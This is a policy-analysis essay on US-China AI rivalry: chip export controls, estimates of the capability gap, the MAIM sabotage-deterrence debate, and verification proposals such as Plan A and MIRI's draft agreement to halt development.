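Renting chips in overseas data centres was a large gap in the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that these centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The practice was publicly known by January 2025, when the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was among the biggest customers of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. The November rule still seems to let a Chinese company rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected data centres. Chips split up this way would be of little use for training a frontier model, but they could be enough to run a finished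 one for many users.

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a third country and send them on. Alibaba rented computing power from one suspected intermediary, the Singapore company Megaspeed, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies abroad to install software that can locate its chips, although an industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and possibly unworkable.

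Chip controls do much less to prevent distillation, in which a developer sends an American model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). To prevent it, American companies have to detect and block the accounts involved.

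### How far behind China is

In May 2026, McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind the United States. That matches an evaluation published the same month by the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026). The centre compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, with American models in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics. It modelled the chance of success on a task as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Fitting this formula to all the results put every model on one scale. DeepSeek's model scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

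On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, the same model was only about two months behind. CAISI included tests that are not public, which a developer cannot prepare for. The gap also varied by field. DeepSeek's model answered 90% of difficult science questions, compared with 96% for the best American model, but solved only 32% of the hacking exercises, compared with 71%.

Other measures give a similar range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in the summer that leading Chinese open-weight models (those anyone can download) matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese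 AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Part of the difference comes from timing. The gap shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model and grows again when American companies release new models of their own. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on one index when it came out in July and ninth by mid-September, although the model had not changed. These comparisons also leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the real American lead is probably somewhat longer than the published one.

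A lead in months is also hard to translate into power. McGuire says AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, a lead of eight months would make American models 4 times as capable as their rivals, 18 months about 23 times, and 24 months 64 times. The doubling rate is rough, but it explains why he calls such a lead "an eternity in AI development".

### McGuire's argument for pressure

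McGuire sees three ways to get China to negotiate seriously about AI safety. Washington could let China catch up and hope for the best, wait for a disaster to frighten it, or extend the American lead until Beijing has more to fear from American AI than it could gain by racing. He favours extending the lead while holding talks limited to safety.

He first claims that Beijing will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. China's complaints about chips in Geneva in 2024 and its long resistance to arms control support this. But Washington has not offered to limit its own AI either, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to a mutual offer. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, which shows concern about those risks but not a willingness to fall behind.

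The claim is still plausible because Americans reason the same way. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. China can hardly be expected to stop trying to catch up if the United States will not risk its lead.

McGuire then claims that much tighter controls could widen the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He doesn't show how he arrived at these figures, but the forecast by the Institute for Progress allows a rough check. Suppose the United States stopped all renting and smuggling and China could not replace any of the lost chips. China would then have about 60% of the computing power it is forecast to have at the end of 2027. If its computing power doubles every year, it would need about nine months to make up the loss, so the lead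 would grow to about 17 months. If its computing power quadruples every year, it would need only about four months, and the lead would grow to about 12.

McGuire would also end licensed chip sales and close the gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools, which could add several months. His estimate is therefore possible, but only with near-perfect enforcement in dozens of countries. The calculation also assumes that models improve strictly in line with computing power, whereas distillation and better training methods let developers do more with fewer chips. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), written after the November rule, suggests a gap of up to nine months, barely more than the eight McGuire started from.

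The last step, that a wide lead would make China bargain, has the least evidence. McGuire expects Beijing to want limits on American AI by then, and to keep its own promises because superior American models could catch it cheating. Nuclear history only partly supports him. In 1946, when the United States alone had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. When the two countries signed the 1963 test ban, the United States still had several times as many warheads, which fits McGuire's view better. But they didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

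A bargain would also require the United States to accept limits when it was furthest ahead and least needed them. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the answer is "as large as possible", China could fall two years behind and still be offered no agreement. If export controls stay out of the dialogue, as McGuire insists, Chinese officials also could not earn any relief through better conduct on safety.

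In a policy memo described by Domino Theory, Anthropic argues that if Chinese models catch up, developers in both countries will rush their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate. If so, a longer American lead could make AI safer even without an agreement with China, provided that American companies used the time for safety work instead of extending the lead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

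### What the controls might cost

Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. The Straits Times reports that Bessent told CNBC Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right about the motive, Beijing is already accepting slower progress in order to become independent later.

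How much leverage the controls give Washington depends on how long the race lasts. McGuire estimates that the AI computing power China produces this year will equal only about 2% of what American companies have. If that share doubled every year, it would still be 16% after three years, so the controls could hold China back for most of a short race. After six years China would have caught up, and Washington would have lost its leverage. Controls on chipmaking tools are meant to prevent such rapid growth, but nobody can be sure how much they slow it.

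A more immediate worry is that the controls make safety talks look like part of an effort to contain China. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, criticised Anthropic's memo for not explaining how cooperation on safety would survive the "sharper competitive denial" it recommends. He thinks that publicly describing Chinese progress as the result of theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. China's reaction to the November rule partly supports his view. Its foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*), but its commerce ministry's statement both threatened countermeasures and appealed for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

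Controls can also leave American negotiators with less to offer. A president can relax a Commerce Department rule fairly quickly, but could not promise Blackwell chips to Beijing while the ban in the defence bill was in force. Hawks would consider this an advantage because they fear Trump might trade the chips away.

### Chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider easing its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. He told The Wire China that the controls are "an act of aggression" and that they have not stopped China from building powerful AI.

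Few others support the exchange. McGuire rejects it because it would give up the lead his strategy depends on. Singer, who supports the dialogue, also wants Washington to refuse any deal of this kind, as it did in 2024.

If the United States traded chips for safety commitments, American officials could count the chips they delivered but could not easily check whether a Chinese laboratory had tested its models properly. If China broke its promise, it would keep the chips and have more computing power for the models that worried Washington. The deal would also teach Beijing to withhold safety measures until it was offered something in return. This should trouble supporters of dialogue in particular, because many of these measures would protect China too.

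Rented computing power would be a better concession, because the data centre's operator can cut it off. The Commerce Department could in principle license a Chinese developer to use chips abroad for as long as it allowed outside testing of its models. That would solve the problem of getting the chips back, but inspectors still could not see models the developer trained at home. Renting would also help China close the gap, so McGuire would presumably oppose it as well.

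### Pressure and talks in 2026

The American and Chinese governments both applied new pressure several times in 2026 and kept meeting. On 5 August China answered a series of American restrictions with a package that included tighter export controls on drones, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) adds that Beijing barred Chinese companies from dealing with seven American companies and organisations. The table shows what happened to contact between the two governments after this and later steps.

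| Date | New pressure | Contact afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | China's trade countermeasures | Xi visits Washington in September, and the two governments extend their trade truce |
| 8 September | American agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation | The same visit goes ahead two weeks later |
| 16 November | US limits on rented computing power | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen three days later |
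| 25 November | Proposed US tariffs of 20% on Chinese goods | December meeting at the G20 still planned |
| 30 November | US warning to companies about doing business in China; Chinese plan to restrict exports of humanoid robots | December meeting still planned |

Beijing even made a friendly gesture after the November chip rule by extending its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed the ban in 2024 in retaliation for earlier chip controls, and later suspended it as part of the trade truce. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, and Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse, but it announced the extension three days before then. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but could still escalate if Washington's next step went further.

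This is good evidence against the claim that any serious pressure ends contact, but much weaker evidence for McGuire's programme, because China had reasons to be patient that may not last. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told AFP that Xi wants stable relations before the Communist Party congress in October 2027, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026). Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks Beijing was reassured when Trump pressed Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China, who had resigned as chief executive in November.

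Chinese officials may therefore have tolerated the chip rule partly because they expected Trump to soften it. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributes the rule to the Huang scandal, while a Chinese academic quoted by Global Times attributes it to American domestic politics. A lasting campaign of maximum pressure would give Beijing much less reason to wait for the rules to soften.

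There is also little reason to credit the controls with bringing China into talks. McGuire himself says that Beijing had long wanted a dialogue on AI, and when it agreed to one in May, Washington had recently loosened the controls by approving H200 sales. It is just as hard to tell how much the pressure harmed the talks, since they produced little before or after the November rule and we can't observe what they would have achieved without it.

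The summits are also weak evidence of how technical talks would go, because presidents can meet for an hour while their officials withhold information from one another. Early 2027 will provide a harder test. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and by mid-February foreign data centres will need licences to keep renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If Chinese engineers still come to compare testing methods after their laboratories have lost access to that computing power, McGuire's combination of pressure and dialogue will look much more workable.

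## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Export controls can slow a rival's AI development, but they cannot stop a government that already has enough chips. Threatening sabotage is a much harsher form of pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, argues that states will threaten to disable any foreign AI project that seems about to give its owner dominance over everyone else. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

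### Why a state might disable a rival's project

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning in reply to critics. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop new weapons so fast that it could overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the technology peacefully. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger, so they have a reason to intervene whether they expect the project to succeed or fail.

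The threat of sabotage is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and design their successors. A recursion could turn the American lead of about eight months into an overwhelming advantage, because these systems might do years of research in a few months. A government that expected this would want to act while it still could.

The paper's ladder of responses runs from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres or even on targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps give the rival a chance to back down and show that worse may follow. If the threat works, neither government escalates far. Each concludes that an open bid for dominance would fail, keeps its own projects below the level that alarms the other, and eventually accepts inspections as a safer way for both to keep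 watch.

MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests, because a state following MAIM attacks before its rival's project is finished, whereas a nuclear power following MAD retaliates after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on both sides knowing that neither could win by striking first.

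The threat of sabotage can restrain governments only if each can see what the other's AI project is doing, can disrupt it, knows which acts would provoke a response, and expects to be better off holding back. In 2026, governments are closest to being able to disrupt each other's projects and furthest from expecting to benefit by holding back.

### Seeing the other side's progress

Frontier data centres are enormous, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres in general as costly to conceal. But a building looks the same from outside whether its chips are answering customers' questions or designing a new model. American testers could measure DeepSeek V4 Pro because they had the model, but they would not have the unreleased models that a company would use internally for recursive self-improvement. American developers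 publish fewer of their best models than Chinese developers do, so Beijing would depend on spies more than Washington would.

Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", so spying may be easy for now. Barnett and Scher point out that relying on this would be awkward, because security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for a rival government to look inside and interfere. Security may also improve. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can already use proven technology to protect models from the most capable foreign states. The design is for running finished models, but if a company could protect its training equally well, its rival would be unsure what it was building.

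Speed matters as much as visibility. Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If a rival takes two months to notice and another month to act, it cannot stop a project that needs ten weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, taking months or years to produce superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that it would happen too fast for rivals to identify and answer. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so this disagreement rests on forecasts.

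The paper's remedy for poor visibility is to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a government can hardly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect without them. It could instead threaten to punish a refusal to allow inspections, which anyone can see, but it would then be threatening to attack a project that might be harmless.

### Being able to disrupt it

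Data centres are hard to defend against physical attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on privately owned data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens more targets belonging to American companies. Iran was already at war, though, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether a government would attack a data centre in peacetime.

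Stopping a superpower's AI development would be much harder than damaging three buildings. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is limited too, because developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In exercises he has taken part in, players acting for the United States and China slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage, but he has yet to see it halt development. A handful of exercises is weak evidence, but the results fit the technical argument.

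The threat may also become less effective over time. Barnett and Scher suggest that each side could run out of ways to sabotage the other as the other repairs the weaknesses it has exploited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will keep reducing the need for huge data centres, so deterrence could slow AI progress but is unlikely to stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this. They want MAIM to give governments some years to set up a system of verification.

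A threatened government could also bury its data centres or spread the work across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take time and money away from AI development and would reveal the government's intentions. The first point is convincing, at least for the next few years. The second is much weaker, because a government might take these steps purely for defence, as Mazarr recommends the United States do by hiding, dispersing and hardening its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes a more resilient American AI industry, but not as a way to win the race. Beijing could easily mistake either plan for preparation to seize dominance, which is another case of the security dilemma. If hardening did keep out spies and hackers, a rival could threaten the data centres only with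 missiles.

### Knowing what triggers a response

AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect a "salami slicing" problem, in which a rival advances in steps too small to justify an attack. Suppose AI systems do half of a company's research this year, 70% next year and 90% the year after. Recursive self-improvement has clearly begun by the time they do all of it, but no earlier step looks like an act of war. Abecassis adds that a model built to be good at programming will also be better at AI research, so a company could approach the threshold for an attack while developing an ordinary product.

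Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat does not need a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This supports the argument only modestly, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A national blackout would also be obvious, leaving only the question of how much damage would bring retaliation, whereas governments could disagree about whether a recursion is happening at all.

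Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, and a government would have years to respond instead of weeks. But such a line would prevent the development of advanced AI, including much that is useful. Both countries have also already built far more than would leave a comfortable margin, so they would have to agree to dismantle some of it.

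### Why the rival would hold back

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise an objection that MAIM's defenders have not fully answered. A government loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well continue the project.

Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 points, and values both holding back and losing its project to sabotage at 0. Even if it expects sabotage to succeed nine times in ten, racing is worth 10 points on average, which is more than holding back. The threat deters the government only if sabotage would also do it more than about 11 points of other harm, such as wasted investment or a wider conflict, or if it values holding back at more than 10.

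Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to spend heavily on defences, and it might choose a less dangerous method than a recursion to avoid provoking an attack. This is a good argument that the threat would slow a race, though slowing a rival is less than the paper promises. A threat to do more damage would deter more strongly, but Abecassis warns that this means threatening things other than the AI project, which increases the risk of war.

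Making restraint more attractive is the safer option. Beijing would have more reason to hold back if it believed that Washington would also hold back and would not later attack it. Neither government has yet made such an offer. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) argues that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A country that held back could therefore be in most danger after its rival had built AGI.

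Their low estimate also casts doubt on Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate. In an article that RAND summarises, Burdette and three colleagues list preventive war among six ways AI might cause a war, and conclude that it probably won't. If they are right, MAIM is less necessary, and a threat to attack is also less believable.

### Retaliation and mistaken blame

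China and the United States could answer an attack on their data centres with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not do when its enrichment plants were bombed. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. An American president who suspected this would treat a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the vague American warning about cyberattacks as a successful deterrent, and that warning could also deter China from sabotaging an American AI project.

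Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage threats and in an American race for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for most of this danger, and they consider an attempt to gain total dominance an act of aggression in itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. Their uncertainty seems justified, since nobody has tried either.

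A victim might also blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney fear that advanced AI could imitate another state's methods so well that nobody could trace an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who would carry out the attack. This is hard to reconcile with their wish for early attacks to communicate "rising discomfort". A company whose training run fails may blame a technical fault. If it suspects sabotage but does not know who was responsible, its government cannot tell whose demand to meet.

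### How false alarms change the decision

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which a government considers firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system there. The government might make this mistake because the rival has started to hide its work.

The following numbers are invented and only illustrate the choice. Suppose a successful bid for dominance would cost the threatened government 100 points. A strike stops a real bid half the time, and costs 20 points in retaliation and damaged relations whether the bid is real or not. If p is the probability that a warning is true, striking makes sense when

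p × 0.5 × 100 > 20, or p > 0.4.

The government should therefore strike unless the chance that the alarm is false is above 60%. If real bids are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 intelligence assessments concern a real bid, and that analysts correctly raise the alarm in 45 of them. The share of alarms that are false then depends on how often analysts also raise the alarm in the 950 harmless cases.

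| False warnings in 950 harmless cases | Chance that a warning is false | Average gain from striking |
|---|---|---|
| 190 (20%) | 81% | −10 |
| 48 (5%) | 52% | +4 |
| 19 (2%) | 30% | +15 |

Subtracting a further 10 points for an attack on a harmless project, because the victim would then start racing in secret, would lower the middle row to about −1.

Fear of losing the race changes the result more than better intelligence does. A government that thinks losing would end its independence might put the loss at 1,000 points instead of 100. The threshold for p then drops from 40% to 4%, and the government would strike even when 81% of warnings are false. The belief that superintelligence brings total domination makes MAIM's threat credible, but it also makes a mistaken attack more likely. If fear of nuclear war also led the government to rate the harm from a strike ten times higher, the threshold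 would return to 40%.

Rehman and his co-authors foresaw the pressure to act early when they warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase that Mazarr repeats. That pressure depends on whether there is time to check a warning. Suppose that within a month, inspections or direct questions would clear 90% of the false warnings, but the rival's improving defences would cut a strike's chance of success from 50% to 40%. In the worst row of the table, 19 false warnings would remain alongside the 45 real ones. Striking after the wait would gain 8 points on average, whereas striking immediately would lose 10. Waiting is clearly better if a recursion takes months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but a government would not have that option if it took days.

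Hendrycks and Khoja also expect attacks on dangerous AI projects to become more acceptable. That would make the threat more credible, but also reduce the political downside of attacking on poor evidence. If the downside of a strike fell from 20 points to 10, the threshold for attacking would fall from 40% to 20%.

Mazarr proposes instead that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making their own harder to disable. If hardening cut a strike's chance of success to one in five, the strike would only break even, even if the warning that prompted it were certainly true. But hiding data centres would also make it harder for the countries to gather intelligence on each other, and Mazarr's plan relies on that intelligence being good. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment at which one country gains absolute power.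 The promises would be much harder to keep if a recursion produced a sudden leap instead.

### How much contact MAIM requires

A government cannot deliberately stay within a limit it doesn't know about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, arguing that MAIM can restrain the main decision-makers only if they already believe in it. These decision-makers must think that their own project risks an attack, which usually requires understanding why the other side finds it so frightening. As of 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly expressed this belief. In their September announcements, they mentioned no limit on what either country may build and no consequence for exceeding one.

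Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, but they want governments to discuss which developments they would consider unacceptable and to keep clarifying this as the technology changes. A reply posted on the paper's behalf under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests official and unofficial talks for this purpose. Barnett and Scher would add emergency contact and clear ways to de-escalate. After a cyberattack, for example, the attacker would need to say that it had no further targets and explain how the victim could prevent another attack.

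The planned incident channel would not suit these conversations well if it follows Karson and Koh's design, which excludes clearly hostile acts by a state. Technical staff could still use it to clear up a false alarm. But only people with authority over military and intelligence operations could explain what their government would attack, and China's military has repeatedly refused American calls during a crisis.

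Hendrycks and his co-authors favour extreme pressure, but they also want continuing contact and hope both sides will eventually accept inspections, so they do not advocate pure hostility. They come closest to it in what they call the worst case, where all other communication has failed and early attacks have to show that a rival has crossed a line. Experience with sanctions suggests this would work badly, since targets complied far more often with specific demands than with ambiguous ones. Sabotage could also destroy the contact that MAIM relies on, much as attacks on Iran have made its talks with the United States harder.

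Others may threaten sabotage without also pursuing talks. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's hazard database, records one such proposal, which critics widely called reckless, according to the entry's AI-generated summary. The think tank proposed that Washington consider strikes if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to building AGI first. Such an attack might delay China's project, but the threat of one would deter China only if its leaders knew which breakthrough would provoke it and believed they would not be attacked if they stopped short.

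## Agreements that do not depend on trust

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that threats of sabotage will eventually lead to inspections. Other writers would start with inspections, and they answer the objection that a rival will cheat with an agreement in which the other side notices cheating early and the cheater loses more than it gains. The Soviet Union could secretly break the Biological Weapons Convention because the treaty provided no inspectors and germs are easy to hide. Frontier AI, by contrast, needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories can make. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientific advisers, therefore treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check.

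Two proposals work this idea out in detail. One would slow AI development and the other would halt it.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "Plan A", a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it.

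Both countries would first declare where their AI chips are and how many they have. They would tell chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to the factories. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would help investigators trace the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The article's author, Scott Alexander, wrote parts of the plan, so he is not an independent judge of it.

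The chips would then go to licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other country could check the monitoring equipment. Alexander expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, estimates the cost at a few billion dollars at the start, plus 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. If these figures are roughly right, cost is not a serious obstacle.

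The main limit on training is a ban on rapid "intelligence explosions", the recursion that MAIM is meant to deter. Developers would publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. The two governments would set a cap on model capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once models matched the best human experts and use those models to work on making more capable ones safe.

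If the agreement collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more chips than when it began. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 but only about a month away by 2033. Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the computing capacity that the other has added since the deal. One method is to design the new chips so that they stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code. The other is to put new American data centres somewhere like Mongolia and new Chinese ones somewhere like Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's homeland. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before the rival could seize them. The arrangement resembles MAIM, except that both governments would agree beforehand on what the other could destroy.

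This would make a breakdown less dangerous, but it would also give each country a way to cripple the other's economy for unrelated reasons. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a blogger's critique, suggests that China might use it if the American economy came to depend on chips more than China's did. The same critic points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would disagree about whether a dangerous kind of AI training had begun.

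Plan A also has no fixed procedure for settling such disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider unsafe, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The Plan A team replied to the critic that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. The reply is fair if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but few governments would expose so much of their economy without knowing how they could defend themselves against a false accusation.

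Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that it or something like it will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The odds of adoption are a guess about politics, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already revised his.

### The draft agreement to halt development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt that might last for decades. The draft agreement measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

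| Computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would start below the amount of training compute that developers have already used. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using models like this, but nobody could train another on that scale.

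The draft also bans any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An owner cannot avoid the limit by putting the chips in different buildings, because chips that work together or share a fast connection count as one group.

A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about half of that in practice. Sixteen H100s would therefore need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. An owner who stayed within the limit could secretly carry out a training run that should have been monitored, but would need years to train a new model on a banned scale. The limit gives less protection against further training of an existing model, because the same 16 chips would reach the threshold for that, 10²³ FLOP, in about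 five months.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, a parallel version of the text, lists possible methods, including tamper-proof cameras, power and heat measurements, and repeating some declared computations elsewhere. To find undeclared chips, governments would combine sales records with electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V* predicts that officials would locate large data centres within days or weeks. It also notes that a government could undermine the search in its own country, so its rivals would need evidence from elsewhere too.

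A government that suspected another state would first use the draft's dispute process. If the accused state refused to stop, members would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then to other ways of disrupting the project. The last stage, "protective actions", could include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members could also take these steps against countries that never joined, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

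Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. The 2015 cyber pledge depended on the thief's intent and had no such presumption.

Enforcement looks much more credible against a small country than against the United States or China. The two would lead the agreement as the first members of its executive council, and neither could safely bomb the other's data centres. If one refused to comply, the other's most believable threat would be to resume its own development. That threat could be enough if both governments feared superintelligence as much as Scher and colleagues do, but the researchers concede that neither government did in 2025. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would require less political will.

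### What a cheater could do with hidden chips

Suppose a country hides 1.5% of its chips when an agreement begins and never acquires more. If all its chips together would need one year to build superintelligence with today's methods, the hidden chips would need about 67 years (1/0.015) unless the methods improved.

But methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level has been falling threefold every year. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, the hidden project finishes after *t* years, where

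0.015 × (gᵗ − 1) / ln g = W

and W is the number of years the work would take with all the country's chips and today's methods. Nobody knows W, so the table shows two values.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time to finish if W = 1 | Time to finish if W = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 years | 333 years |
| 1.2-fold | 14 years | 23 years |
| 1.5-fold | 8 years | 12 years |
| 3-fold | 4 years | 5 years |

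At the historical rate, the cheater could succeed within four or five years. Plan A calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade. With W = 1, this simple model gives a result that long only if the computing needed falls by less than about 1.4-fold a year. Finding more of the chips would help less than slowing the research. If inspectors reduced the hidden share to 0.1% but methods kept improving threefold a year, the cheater would need about six years instead of four.

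The model could be wrong in either direction. A small team might choose its experiments more carefully than a large company does, and so get more out of each chip. But many improvements may be useful only to projects with huge numbers of chips. One participant in the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project announcement thinks about 90% of them are.

Plan A's openness makes the problem worse, because a secret project could copy every method that the public ones publish. To limit this, Plan A would slow the search for better methods, so that progress comes mainly from adding chips. Critics in the same discussion want to stop researchers from sharing new methods at all. Kokotajlo replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge how safe AI is, although he was open to stricter rules with enough political support.

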